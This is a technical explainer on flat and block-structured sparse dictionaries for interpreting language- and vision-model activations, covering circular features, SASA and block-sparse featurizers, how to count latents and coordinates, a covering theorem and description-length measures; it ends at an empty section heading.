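# Comparing sparse dictionaries whose latents have several dimensions: sparsity, description length and interpretability scores

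## Flat and structured dictionaries of neural network activations

A sparse dictionary is a tool for interpreting the internal state of a neural network. While a network processes a word or a patch of an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which later layers use in their own computations. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and 4,096 in the larger Mistral-7B. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning. A dictionary rewrites the vector as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that a person can name each part.

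The hope rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features (properties of its input) than its activation vectors have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at a time, the interference between them stays small. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the dictionary therefore needs many more directions than the space has dimensions, so that each input can use a few of them and leave the rest at zero.

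### The sparse autoencoder

The standard way to learn such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that someone trains on the stored activations of a large one. Its encoder is a linear map that computes one number for each unit of the dictionary, or latent. A selection step then sets most of these numbers to zero. ReLU selection zeroes the negative ones, while TopK selection keeps the k largest and zeroes the others. The decoder adds up what is left:

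$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{G} z_j\, d_j$$

Here G is the number of latents, z_j is the value of latent j for this input, and d_j is its decoder column, a fixed direction in activation space. Many SAEs also add a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². This dictionary is flat because each latent has one direction and one value.

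TopK selection caps the number of active latents by construction. A ReLU encoder needs an extra training term to encourage sparsity, usually an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of |z_j|. The decoder columns must then have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a column and halving its coefficient.

L0 is the number of nonzero entries in the code z, and papers usually report its average over many inputs. Its use as a measure of simplicity comes from older work on sparse coding. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on natural images, and its learned parts resembled the small oriented edge detectors of the visual cortex, although sparsity was the only part of the training that favoured this result. The usual explanation, which *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives for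 satellite data, is that allowing only a few latents to be active on any input pushes each one to specialise in a recurring pattern. L0 is also the number of latents someone has to examine to explain one activation.

A lower L0 is not always better, even among flat dictionaries. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when L0 is too low, an SAE mixes correlated features into the same latents, and nearly all of its latents become noisier and harder to interpret. But L0 at least has a clear meaning for a flat dictionary, because each active latent adds one nonzero number and uses one decoder column.

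### Features that need more than one number

The flat design assumes that a feature is a direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, the activations for the days of the week and for the months of the year each lie in order around a circle. Describing a position on a circle in a plane takes two coordinates, but the weekday feature takes up three dimensions. The radius of its circle grows with a further "intensity" direction, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

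Any cloud of points in a plane has two coordinates, so calling a feature two-dimensional requires a test of whether the two dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Formally, the second case is a mixture of two non-overlapping distributions, one of which has fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and a set of dog breeds with one direction per breed an example of parts that are never active together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. A circle is irreducible because, whichever axes one draws, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so the coordinates are never independent. Neither coordinate is zero for more than a small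 share of the points, which rules out the second case.

Real activations satisfy such definitions only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues measured the lowest mutual information between the two axes across all rotations, and the largest share of active points that any one projection places near zero. Among 1,000 candidate clusters in GPT-2, the weekday circle ranked 9th, the year circle 15th and the month circle 28th on a score combining the two measures.

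Some models also use these circles in their computations. Asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral-7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues then moved the day token's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the token's activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could interfere. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic. The search found few other interpretable features of this kind, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare in language models or their clustering method missed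 them.

A flat dictionary can represent a circle with decoder columns along the axes, but adding columns between them makes the representation sparser. For example, two columns along the axes reproduce a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 with coefficients of 0.71 each, so L0 is 2 and the ℓ1 penalty is proportional to 1.41. A single extra column at 45 degrees reproduces the same point with an L0 of 1 and a penalty proportional to 1. The same holds for every other angle between the axes, so training tends to produce many columns around the circle, each active on one stretch of it, which is called tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove for the ℓ1 penalty that if a feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace and the penalty is not too strong, adding any direction between the axes lowers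 the best achievable loss, even though the axes already span the subspace. The proof does not carry over to TopK training.

Engels and colleagues also relied on tiling to find the circles. They grouped the decoder columns of ordinary SAEs by similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

### Latents with several coordinates

A structured dictionary makes the group a single unit from the start. In its basic form, this unit is a block latent, which has b decoder columns instead of the single column of a flat latent. For an activation x, the computation is as follows.

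1. The encoder computes b coordinates for each latent g, a short vector z_g.
2. The Euclidean norm ‖z_g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, gives each latent one score.
3. The k latents with the largest norms keep all their coordinates. Every other latent gets zeros throughout.
4. The decoder multiplies each surviving vector by that latent's matrix of b columns, D_g, and adds the results:

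$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g\, z_g$$

Suppose each latent has two dimensions (b = 2), selection keeps one latent (k = 1), and three latents have coordinates (3, 3), (4, 0) and (1, −2). Their norms are 4.24, 4 and 2.24, so selection keeps the first latent, although the second has the largest single coordinate. Selection is sparse across latents because it keeps only k of them, but it keeps all b coordinates of each one it selects.

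The coordinates inside a block have no fixed axes. If Q is any rotation of the b coordinates, we can rotate the encoder's output for that block from z_g to Qz_g and replace D_g by D_gQᵀ. The latent's contribution is then D_gQᵀQz_g = D_gz_g, as before, because QᵀQ is the identity. Rotation also preserves the norm of z_g, so the same latents are active. The training objective therefore has the same value for every choice of axes. In the example, a 45-degree rotation takes (3, 3) to (4.24, 0), so one of the two coordinates becomes zero on this input although the latent and its contribution have not changed.

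So the second coordinate of a block has little meaning on its own. Rotation preserves the norm, which gives the latent's presence, and the location of the point D_gz_g in the subspace, which gives its position. To display positions, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, fit a principal component analysis to each block's contributions, which orders the axes by how much the contributions vary along them. The freedom to rotate also explains why these designs have no ReLU on the coordinates. A ReLU would keep only non-negative values and confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane.

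When b = 1, the norm is an absolute value and the block latent becomes a flat latent. Several papers use this case as their SAE baseline, so the baseline differs from the block dictionary only in b. However, it is slightly more flexible than an SAE with non-negative codes, because a signed latent can represent both directions along its line.

### SASA and the block-sparse featurizers

Dalili and Mahdavi built Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) for language models. SASA follows the four steps above, with block latents called "groups", and adds a penalty on the nuclear norm of each product D_gE_g, where E_g is the part of the encoder that belongs to group g. This product maps an activation to the group's contribution, and its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its main directions. The penalty shrinks all of them, so a group with six coordinates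 can end up using two. Rotating the coordinates inside a group doesn't change the product, so it doesn't change the penalty either. For GPT-2 Small, they trained 4,096 groups of six columns on layer 7, with 20 groups active per token; for Mistral-7B, they worked on layer 8. In Mistral-7B, a single group represents the months as a complete ring in calendar order. Two groups account for 67% of the total norm among the groups that respond to month names, whereas the 12 strongest latents of a flat SAE account for 28% of the activation among its month latents, though the two percentages measure slightly different things. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, with one feature in isolation, the best solution under their objective puts all of it in one group. They leave open whether the encoder picks the right groups when several features overlap, as they do in a real model.

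Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire developed block-sparse featurizers (BSF) on vision models: the image encoder DINOv3, the older classifier InceptionV1 and the image generator SDXL. They hypothesize that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional curves or surfaces, and propose three ways to compute the code, all of which use the linear decoder above.

$$
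\begin{aligned}
\text{Vanilla:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(Wx + c)\\
\text{Grassmannian:}\quad & z = \Pi_k(\gamma D^{\top}x), \quad D_g^{\top}D_g = I\\
\text{Group Lasso:}\quad & z = \mathrm{sh}_\theta(Wx + c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Π_k keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. The Vanilla variant learns its encoder weights W and offsets c independently of the decoder D. The Grassmannian variant reuses the decoder as its encoder, requires the columns within each block to be orthonormal, and learns one scale factor γ for the whole dictionary. The Group Lasso variant has no fixed k. Its operation sh_θ shortens every block's vector by a learned threshold θ and removes blocks whose norm is below θ. With a threshold of 1, a block of norm 5 shrinks to 4 and a block of norm 0.8 is removed. A penalty on the sum of the block norms reduces the number of blocks that remain. This number varies between inputs, so comparisons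 with the other variants have to use its average.

On synthetic data with known curves and surfaces, Fel and colleagues found that a single BSF block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of a feature, against about 53% for a TopK SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on a different synthetic set and also found that BSF did better than an SAE, though it recovered less than in the first test. The Grassmannian variant reached 77%, while an SAE with the same number of parameters reached 36%, or 65% once a second procedure had grouped its latents after training. Some features split across two blocks even when the dictionary had as many blocks as there were features. On DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most of the features they examined were spread over several blocks.

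A single group can also contain several concepts. One SASA group in GPT-2 covers days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. A block latent is a unit of the dictionary and may not correspond to a single feature of the network, so this needs to be checked.

### Latents that trace a curve

The points that a block produces need not fill its subspace. For example, a helix is a one-dimensional curve that spans three dimensions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that one block with three coordinates reconstructs the whole helix, while an SAE uses many latents that each cover part of it. Fel and colleagues found a similar case in a real network, InceptionV1, which has a well-known family of neurons that detect curved lines at different orientations. They trained blocks with 16 coordinates on the network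 and found one that responds to every orientation. As the line turns through a full circle, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. Although only one angle changes, 89% of the loop's variance lies in six dimensions, which form three planes where the loop winds around once, twice and three times respectively.

A dictionary could store the curve itself, as a latent with a strength and a position along the curve. The decoder would turn the position into a point in activation space. It would have to be nonlinear, since a linear decoder can only produce flat subspaces, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains for autoencoders in general. A curved latent needs fewer numbers per input than a block around the same curve, but the dictionary has to store a more complicated object.

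Whether a flat or structured dictionary gives the simpler account of a model's activations depends on what is counted. In the GPT-2 comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi, the SASA dictionary and the flat SAEs each have 24,576 decoder columns, and both reconstruct the activations well, the flat ones a little better. SASA describes a token with 20 active latents, and the flat SAEs use about 120. But each SASA latent carries six numbers, so both codes contain about 120 numbers. L0 can mean either the count of active latents or the count of numbers. One could also measure the length of each description in bits, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests for SAE codes.

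## Decide what to count: latents, coordinates or decoder columns

A dictionary's width and L0 both depend on what is counted. The SASA dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small has a width of 4,096 in latents or 24,576 in decoder columns, and an L0 of 20 in latents or 120 in coordinates.

Dalili and Mahdavi count width in columns and L0 in coordinates, while Fel and colleagues count both in latents, so "equal width and equal sparsity" means different things in the two papers. Fel and colleagues plot a block dictionary with 64 active latents of four coordinates each next to a flat dictionary with 64 active latents. The block code then contains 256 numbers and the flat code 64, and the block dictionary stores four times as many columns. Under Dalili and Mahdavi's convention, the same flat dictionary would be compared with a block dictionary with 16 active latents.

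### What each count measures

The active-latent count is the number of latents someone has to look up to explain one activation. The total number of latents is the number of explanations someone has to write. Neither count measures how much there is to explain about each latent, so both favour the structured dictionary. In the extreme case, a single block latent with 768 coordinates could reproduce every activation of GPT-2 Small exactly. We would learn nothing about the network from this latent, even though its active-latent count would be 1.

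The active-coordinate count is the number of values in the code. For block latents, it should be b times the number of active latents, because counting nonzero entries would make the count depend on the arbitrary choice of axes inside each block.

Matching on coordinates favours the flat dictionary. Any 20 SASA groups correspond to a set of 120 columns, but most sets of 120 columns do not divide into 20 complete groups. A flat code with signed values could therefore copy any SASA code, and could also use many sets of columns that SASA can't. Fel and colleagues cite this freedom as the reason a fixed reconstruction budget doesn't give an even comparison. The coordinate count also omits the bits needed to specify which latents are active, and 20 groups need far fewer of these than 120 separate columns.

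The number of decoder columns measures storage. At 768 entries per column, 24,576 columns hold about 18.9 million numbers, whether or not they are grouped. If two dictionaries have the same number of columns, the structured one has fewer latents that can switch on separately. This puts it at a disadvantage if most features need only one number, because a one-dimensional feature in a six-column latent leaves five columns unused. If the dictionaries instead have the same number of latents, the structured one has the advantage because it stores b times as many parameters, where b is the number of columns per latent.

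The choice of unit also affects evaluations. Dalili and Mahdavi test for feature absorption, in which the latents that usually detect a feature are weak or inactive on some inputs and other latents represent it instead. They score each SASA coordinate separately when the feature is a word's first letter, but score the whole group when it is a family of concepts such as weekdays. Only the whole-group score is independent of the axes learned in training.

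### Four dimensions of a feature

"A two-dimensional feature" is ambiguous in a similar way, because four different numbers can serve as its dimension:

- The **intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the feature's shape.
- The **span dimension** is the number of dimensions in the smallest linear subspace that contains the shape.
- The **granted dimension** is b, the number of decoder columns in the latent.
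- The **used dimension** is the number of directions in which the latent's contributions actually vary by a worthwhile amount.

A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle locates a point on it, but its span dimension is at least 2, and is 3 if the plane of the circle misses the origin. Among the synthetic shapes that Fel and colleagues use, a helix has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 3, a sphere has 2 and 3, and a flat disk has 2 and 2. If a circular feature can vary in strength, its points fill a disk and its intrinsic dimension rises to 2. The numbers can differ widely in a real network. The InceptionV1 block for curved lines has 16 dimensions and mostly uses six, although only one angle changes.

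A linear decoder needs at least as many columns as the span dimension, whether its latents are flat or grouped. Only a curved latent could use as few coordinates as the intrinsic dimension.

The notation also varies between papers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses d_i for the intrinsic dimension of feature i and k_i for its span dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi use d_i for the span dimension, as do Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A helix therefore has d_i = 1 in the first paper and d_i = 3 in the other two.

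### How a low flat L0 can hide complexity

A flat dictionary can represent a shape without splitting it. Bhalla and colleagues count a shape as captured if one fixed set of at most k columns, where k is the dimension of the shape's span, reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. They prove that an idealised sparse decoder will capture the shape if the dictionary contains k columns that span the shape's subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and every two columns have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 3, the limit is 0.2. Such a flat code needs as many coordinates as a block latent for the same shape.

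Tiling can instead bring L0 for a circle down from 2 to 1, but understanding the circle then requires finding all the columns and putting them together. L0 is counted separately for each input, so it leaves out the columns that only other inputs use. Fel and colleagues argue that a tight L0 limit should be expected to produce tiling. A full representation of a feature takes up b places in the code, while a single direction that fits one neighbourhood of it takes only one.

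L0 can also be low because latents have merged features. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in a toy model with five features, of which 2.0 are active on average. With L0 set slightly too low, at 1.8, four of the latents picked up part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with theirs. The added part had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when there was no correlation.

Raising L0 does not reliably solve the problem. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on sums of known shapes in 128 dimensions, and the SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer active latents, unrelated shapes shared columns and each shape broke into pieces. Raising L0 further activated many redundant columns for each point and made individual columns less specific.

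### The covering theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many columns a feature needs when too few of them can be active together. Take a single feature whose points lie in a subspace of dimension d, where d is at least 2, and consider only its points of norm t. For each point, we may choose the best k columns in the dictionary, and the error is the distance from the point to the span of those columns. Let N_k(ε) be the smallest number of columns that keeps this error at or below ε for every point. If k is smaller than d, then

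$$N_k(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

Here C is a positive constant that depends on d, k and an angle ρ. The theorem's main assumption, called local richness, is that the feature fills a patch of the subspace's sphere of radius t, made up of every point within an angle ρ of some fixed direction. The bound holds for errors below t sin ρ. Once k reaches d, there are enough columns to reproduce every point exactly, using d perpendicular ones.

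The proof compares areas. The points on the sphere within ε of the span of k columns form a thin band whose area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kN^k ways to choose up to k of N columns, so the bands' total area is at most proportional to kN^k(ε/t)^(d−k). The bands must cover the feature's patch, which has a fixed area. Solving for N gives the bound.

For a full circle with one active column, d = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. C is close to 1, so an error of 10% of the radius requires at least 10 columns. The exact minimum is 16 if coefficients can have either sign. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by 100,000 with one active column, 100 with two, 10 with three and 1.6 with five.

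Local richness excludes several of the shapes above, although Dalili and Mahdavi describe it as a mild condition. A helix spans three dimensions, but its points lie along a curve, so they don't fill a patch of any sphere. With one active column, the number of columns needed to cover the helix grows roughly as t/ε, whereas the formula with d = 3 would give (t/ε)². A feature with seven fixed values needs at most seven columns at any accuracy. So the theorem applies to features that fill their subspace, and we can't tell from the span dimension alone whether a feature does.

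The k in this bound counts only the active columns available to this one feature. An SAE with an L0 of 120 doesn't reserve a fixed number of columns for each feature, and if a six-dimensional feature gets six of the 120, it doesn't have to split. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs with several features by replacing ε with ε + η + μst, where η bounds the noise, s is the number of active features, and μ is the largest cosine between directions from two different features.

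This extension is hard to apply to GPT-2. It counts all the active columns together, so at an L0 of 120 it applies only to features with more than 120 dimensions. It also requires μ(2s − 1) to be less than 1, so with ten active features μ must be below 0.053. In a SASA dictionary for GPT-2 with ten active groups, the median overlap between pairs of groups was 0.131. If the network's own features overlap about as much as these groups do, the condition fails.

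Dalili and Mahdavi ran a more direct check on GPT-2, using 726 SAE reconstructions of words about time. Ten dimensions hold 90% of the reconstructions' variance. When they approximated each reconstruction with a single column, the largest error fell slowly as they made more columns available. The theorem's formula also gives a slow decline, of about 7% for each doubling of the number of columns when d = 10 and k = 1. However, they fitted the height of the theoretical line to the data, so the check tests only its slope.

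The theorem covers every method of choosing columns, including TopK. If a TopK SAE gives a rich feature fewer active columns than the feature has dimensions, its dictionary needs many columns to avoid a large error. But the theorem doesn't show that TopK training leads to this situation, because it doesn't cover how training divides the active columns among features.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty favours extra directions

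Dalili and Mahdavi's result about the ℓ1 penalty is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Suppose the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

with λ = 0.1, the dictionary has one column along each axis, and x is the point (0.71, 0.71) on a circle of radius 1.

1. The columns are perpendicular, so we can choose each coefficient separately. The best z minimises ½(0.71 − z)² + 0.1|z|, which gives z = 0.61. This is soft thresholding: the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ, and any coefficient smaller than λ becomes zero.
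2. The reconstruction is (0.61, 0.61), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). The loss is 0.01 for the error plus 0.121 for the penalty, or 0.131.
3. Now add a third column at 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71). As its coefficient rises from zero, the reconstruction term falls at a rate equal to the dot product of the column with the remaining error, which is 0.141. The penalty rises at a rate of only 0.1, so using the new column lowers the loss.
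4. The best code uses the new column alone, with a coefficient of 0.9. The loss drops to 0.095.

The same argument works for any direction between the axes. If a unit column has coordinates c_j, its dot product with the remaining error is λ times the sum of |c_j|, for inputs whose signs match those of the column. This sum exceeds 1 unless the column lies along an axis. The argument requires a penalty weak enough (λ < t/√d) for some inputs to keep all their coefficients.

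Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary with a column for each axis and spare columns that duplicate them. Rotating one duplicate by any small amount towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, so this dictionary is not even a local minimum. Both proofs assume that there is one feature, spread evenly over a whole sphere, and that every input gets the best possible code, which a trained encoder only approximates.

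The gain from tiling may be small in practice. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on a circle and found that tiling it with more latents, each active less often, lowered the total loss only slightly. Still, columns that tile one circle are not available for other features, so the number of columns in a flat dictionary can be much larger than the number of distinct features.

A TopK SAE has no ℓ1 penalty to reduce. Tiling could still help it, because using one active column instead of two for a circle leaves room in the code for another feature. However, Dalili and Mahdavi note that their ℓ1 analysis does not show that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary.

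### A test with known feature dimensions

To see how splitting depends on dimension, Dalili and Mahdavi built synthetic activations from 256 features in a 768-dimensional space. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and each input had four active features and a little noise. Each dictionary had 4,096 decoder columns. The SASA dictionaries always had four active groups, so groups of 16 columns gave 64 active coordinates and groups of 8 gave 32.

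The table shows the average number of TopK latents or SASA groups per feature, with the explained variance inside the feature's subspace in brackets.

| Dictionary and active coordinates | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 | 2.0 (99.5%) | 8.1 (98.1%) | 17.9 (96.6%) | 25.9 (94.6%) | 31.8 (92.6%) |
| TopK, 32 | 2.0 (99.6%) | 8.0 (98.5%) | 15.0 (96.7%) | 22.7 (94.3%) | 646.8 (47.1%) |
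| SASA, 64 | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.0 (98.9%) | 1.0 (98.4%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.2 (95.6%) |
| SASA, 32 | 1.0 (91.6%) | 1.0 (96.0%) | 1.0 (97.6%) | 2.0 (84.1%) | 2.1 (83.0%) |

With 64 active coordinates, TopK uses about two latents per dimension, probably because its values are non-negative and each axis needs one column for each sign. With 32, the dictionary would look twice as simple if judged by L0 alone. Little changes for features of up to 12 dimensions, but for 16-dimensional features the number of latents per feature jumps from 31.8 to 646.8 and the explained variance halves.

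All features had the same expected squared norm, so a 16-dimensional feature has the smallest expected squared value per coordinate. Its coefficients are likely to be the first to drop out of the top 32.

I would not read 646.8 as the size of a neat tiling, though.

The figure 646.8 is the number of latents that account for 90% of the squared contributions inside the feature's subspace. These can include latents for other features that happen to overlap with it. When a dictionary represents a feature this badly, such overlap could make up much of the total.

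The SASA counts come from a different measure, the number of groups whose columns together span 90% of the feature's subspace, so 646.8 and 2.1 can't be compared directly. Explained variance is the safer comparison. At 32 active coordinates, SASA does better on 16-dimensional features (83.0% against 47.1%) but worse on 12-dimensional features (84.1% against 94.3%) and one-dimensional features (91.6% against 99.6%).

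The setup also suits SASA. Its four active groups match the four active features, and with 16 columns per group it has 256 groups for 256 features, with each group wide enough for the largest feature. With 8 columns per group, the larger features need two groups each, but still only four groups are active. In a real network, nobody knows the number of active features or their dimensions in advance.

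### Counts to state

The table below lists the counts that a report on either kind of dictionary should give, with the values from the GPT-2 comparison. If the number of active latents varies between inputs, the report should give the average on held-out data. If latents differ in width, you have to add up the active coordinates latent by latent.

| Count | What it measures | SASA | Flat SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
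| Latents in the dictionary | Explanations to write | 4,096 | 24,576 |
| Decoder columns | Parameters to store | 24,576 | 24,576 |
| Active latents per token | Latents to look up | 20 | About 120 |
| Active coordinates per token | Numbers to transmit | 120 | About 120 |
| Dimensions granted per latent | Room for position | 6 | 1 |
| Dimensions used per latent | Actual variation | At most 6, to be measured | 1 |

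## Compute the description length of a flat sparse code

L0 leaves out the bits that specify which latents are active, and the number of these bits grows as the dictionary gets wider. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, October 2024) proposed measuring the whole code in bits. Fel and colleagues later applied this method to block latents.

### Bits and entropy

With n bits, a sender can specify one of 2ⁿ options. Specifying one of D equally likely latents therefore takes log₂ D bits, which is 14.6 bits for 25,000 latents. A fractional number of bits makes sense as an average per choice, because the sender can encode many choices together.

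If some messages are more common than others, the sender can save bits by giving them shorter codewords. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses the code a → 0, b → 10, c → 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a run of digits into letters without commas. If half the letters are a, and b and c make up a quarter each, the average length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Codewords of equal length would need 2. Each codeword in this example has length −log₂ p, where p is the probability of its letter, and the average of this quantity is the entropy:

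$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) introduced entropy as a measure of information. No code that a receiver can split unambiguously into codewords has an average length shorter than the entropy.

If a latent is active with probability p, the entropy of whether it is active is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01.

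### Two-part codes and the communication game

A good model of the data allows shorter codes, but the receiver needs the model too. Grünwald's example is a polynomial fitted to a set of points. Extra coefficients add bits to the model's description but leave smaller errors to transmit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part code, in which the first part describes the hypothesis and the second describes the data with its help.

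Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE in the same way. A sender wants to give a friend a large set of activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the sparse code z for each activation, and the friend runs the decoder to get the reconstructions. The total is

$$DL = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\mathrm{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

where the first term covers all the activations. Since the friend only gets reconstructions, the two have to agree beforehand on a tolerance ε for the error. The polynomial code needs no tolerance because its sender also transmits the errors, so a bad fit costs bits. In the SAE version, a bad fit costs nothing as long as it stays within ε. A description length is therefore hard to interpret without the error that goes with it.

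Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the decoder term for large datasets. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents for GPT-2 Small, the decoder has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million entries, which take 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The codes for about 109,000 tokens take the same number of bits, at the 1,405 bits per token calculated next. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds only 0.15 bits per token.

### The bound, worked for GPT-2

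For each active latent, the sender can write down its index, which takes log₂ D bits, and its value, which takes B bits. With L0 active latents, this gives

$$DL \;\lesssim\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This description length is an upper bound because a sender who knows which latents and values are common can use a shorter code. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so a wider dictionary shortens the description only if it lowers L0 enough to offset the added bits.

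Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to Joseph Bloom's public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. They allow 7 bits per value, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because the values are never negative. Doubling the width would have to remove about three of the 65 active latents to keep the description length the same. The table compares the SAE with two extremes: sending the raw activation, and a "one-hot" dictionary that has a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens.

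| Description of one activation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, indices in a list | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| SAE, order of the list ignored | 65 × 7 + log₂ C(25,000, 65) | 1,102 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot, as published | 7 × 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 13,993 |
| One-hot, from the bound | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 |

The second row removes the bits that the bound wastes on the order of the indices. A list of 65 indices can be written in 65! orders, which all represent the same code because the decoder adds up the contributions. The sender can instead number every possible set of 65 latents and transmit only the number of the set, which saves log₂(65!), or about 302 bits. If the number of active latents varies between tokens, the sender also has to transmit that count, which takes at most 15 bits.

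The published one-hot figure contains an error. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking one sequence of 128 tokens takes 128 × 15.6 = 1,999 bits. The single active latent also needs one value, which adds 7 bits. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Interpretability as Compression* calculated 1,999 bits and asked why the published figure was different. The authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a value, and pointed out that 1,999 is still more than 1,405.

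The SAE still has a shorter code than the one-hot dictionary, but the one-hot dictionary's code is now shorter than the raw activation's, unlike in the published version. The example also depends on giving a latent to every possible sequence. A dictionary with one latent for each activation in a dataset of a billion tokens would need only log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits, to identify the right latent. That is far shorter than the SAE's code, although the dictionary is just a copy of the data. The decoder term rules out this dictionary because each activation adds a column of 768 numbers to the decoder. Dropping that term is safe only if the width stays fixed as the dataset grows.

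The comparison with raw activations is also weaker than it looks, because the two codes have different errors. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, whereas sending every entry at 7 bits gives a much smaller error. (The entries can also be negative, so they should take 8 bits each.) If the receiver accepts an error of 7% of the variance, an ideal code for normally distributed entries needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per entry. That is 1,473 bits for all 768 entries, and fewer if some directions vary more than others. The SAE's code may still be shorter, but the fourfold gap in the table is mostly due to the difference in error.

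### The five-step procedure

The bound treats all latents and all values as equally likely. To compare real dictionaries, Ayonrinde and colleagues use measured frequencies:

1. Set a tolerance ε, either for the reconstruction error on held-out data or for the network's own prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 that all meet the tolerance.
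3. Round the values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, and keep the coarsest rounding that still meets it. All latents use the same rounding.
4. Make a histogram of each latent's rounded values, including zero, and calculate its entropy. Add up the entropies:

$$H = -\sum_i \sum_\alpha p^i_\alpha \log_2 p^i_\alpha$$

5. Select the SAE with the smallest total.

Here p^i_α is the share of inputs on which latent i falls into bin α. The SAE selected in this way is called an MDL-SAE, but its training doesn't change. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs a whole set of trained SAEs, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding the entropy to the training loss.

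Because zero has its own bin, the entropy in step 4 covers both whether a latent is active and its value. Suppose the 25,000 latents of the GPT-2 SAE were all equally common. Each would be active on 0.26% of tokens, and encoding whether it is active would take 0.026 bits, or 652 bits for all the latents. That is close to the 647 bits needed to choose an unordered set of 65 latents. Step 4 therefore doesn't encode the order of the active latents, and subtracting the 302 bits for order would be a mistake. If some latents are more common than others, the total is lower.

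The histograms need a lot of data. A latent that activates only a few times in the sample fills only a few bins, so its estimated entropy is too low, and wide dictionaries have many such latents.

### The MNIST experiment

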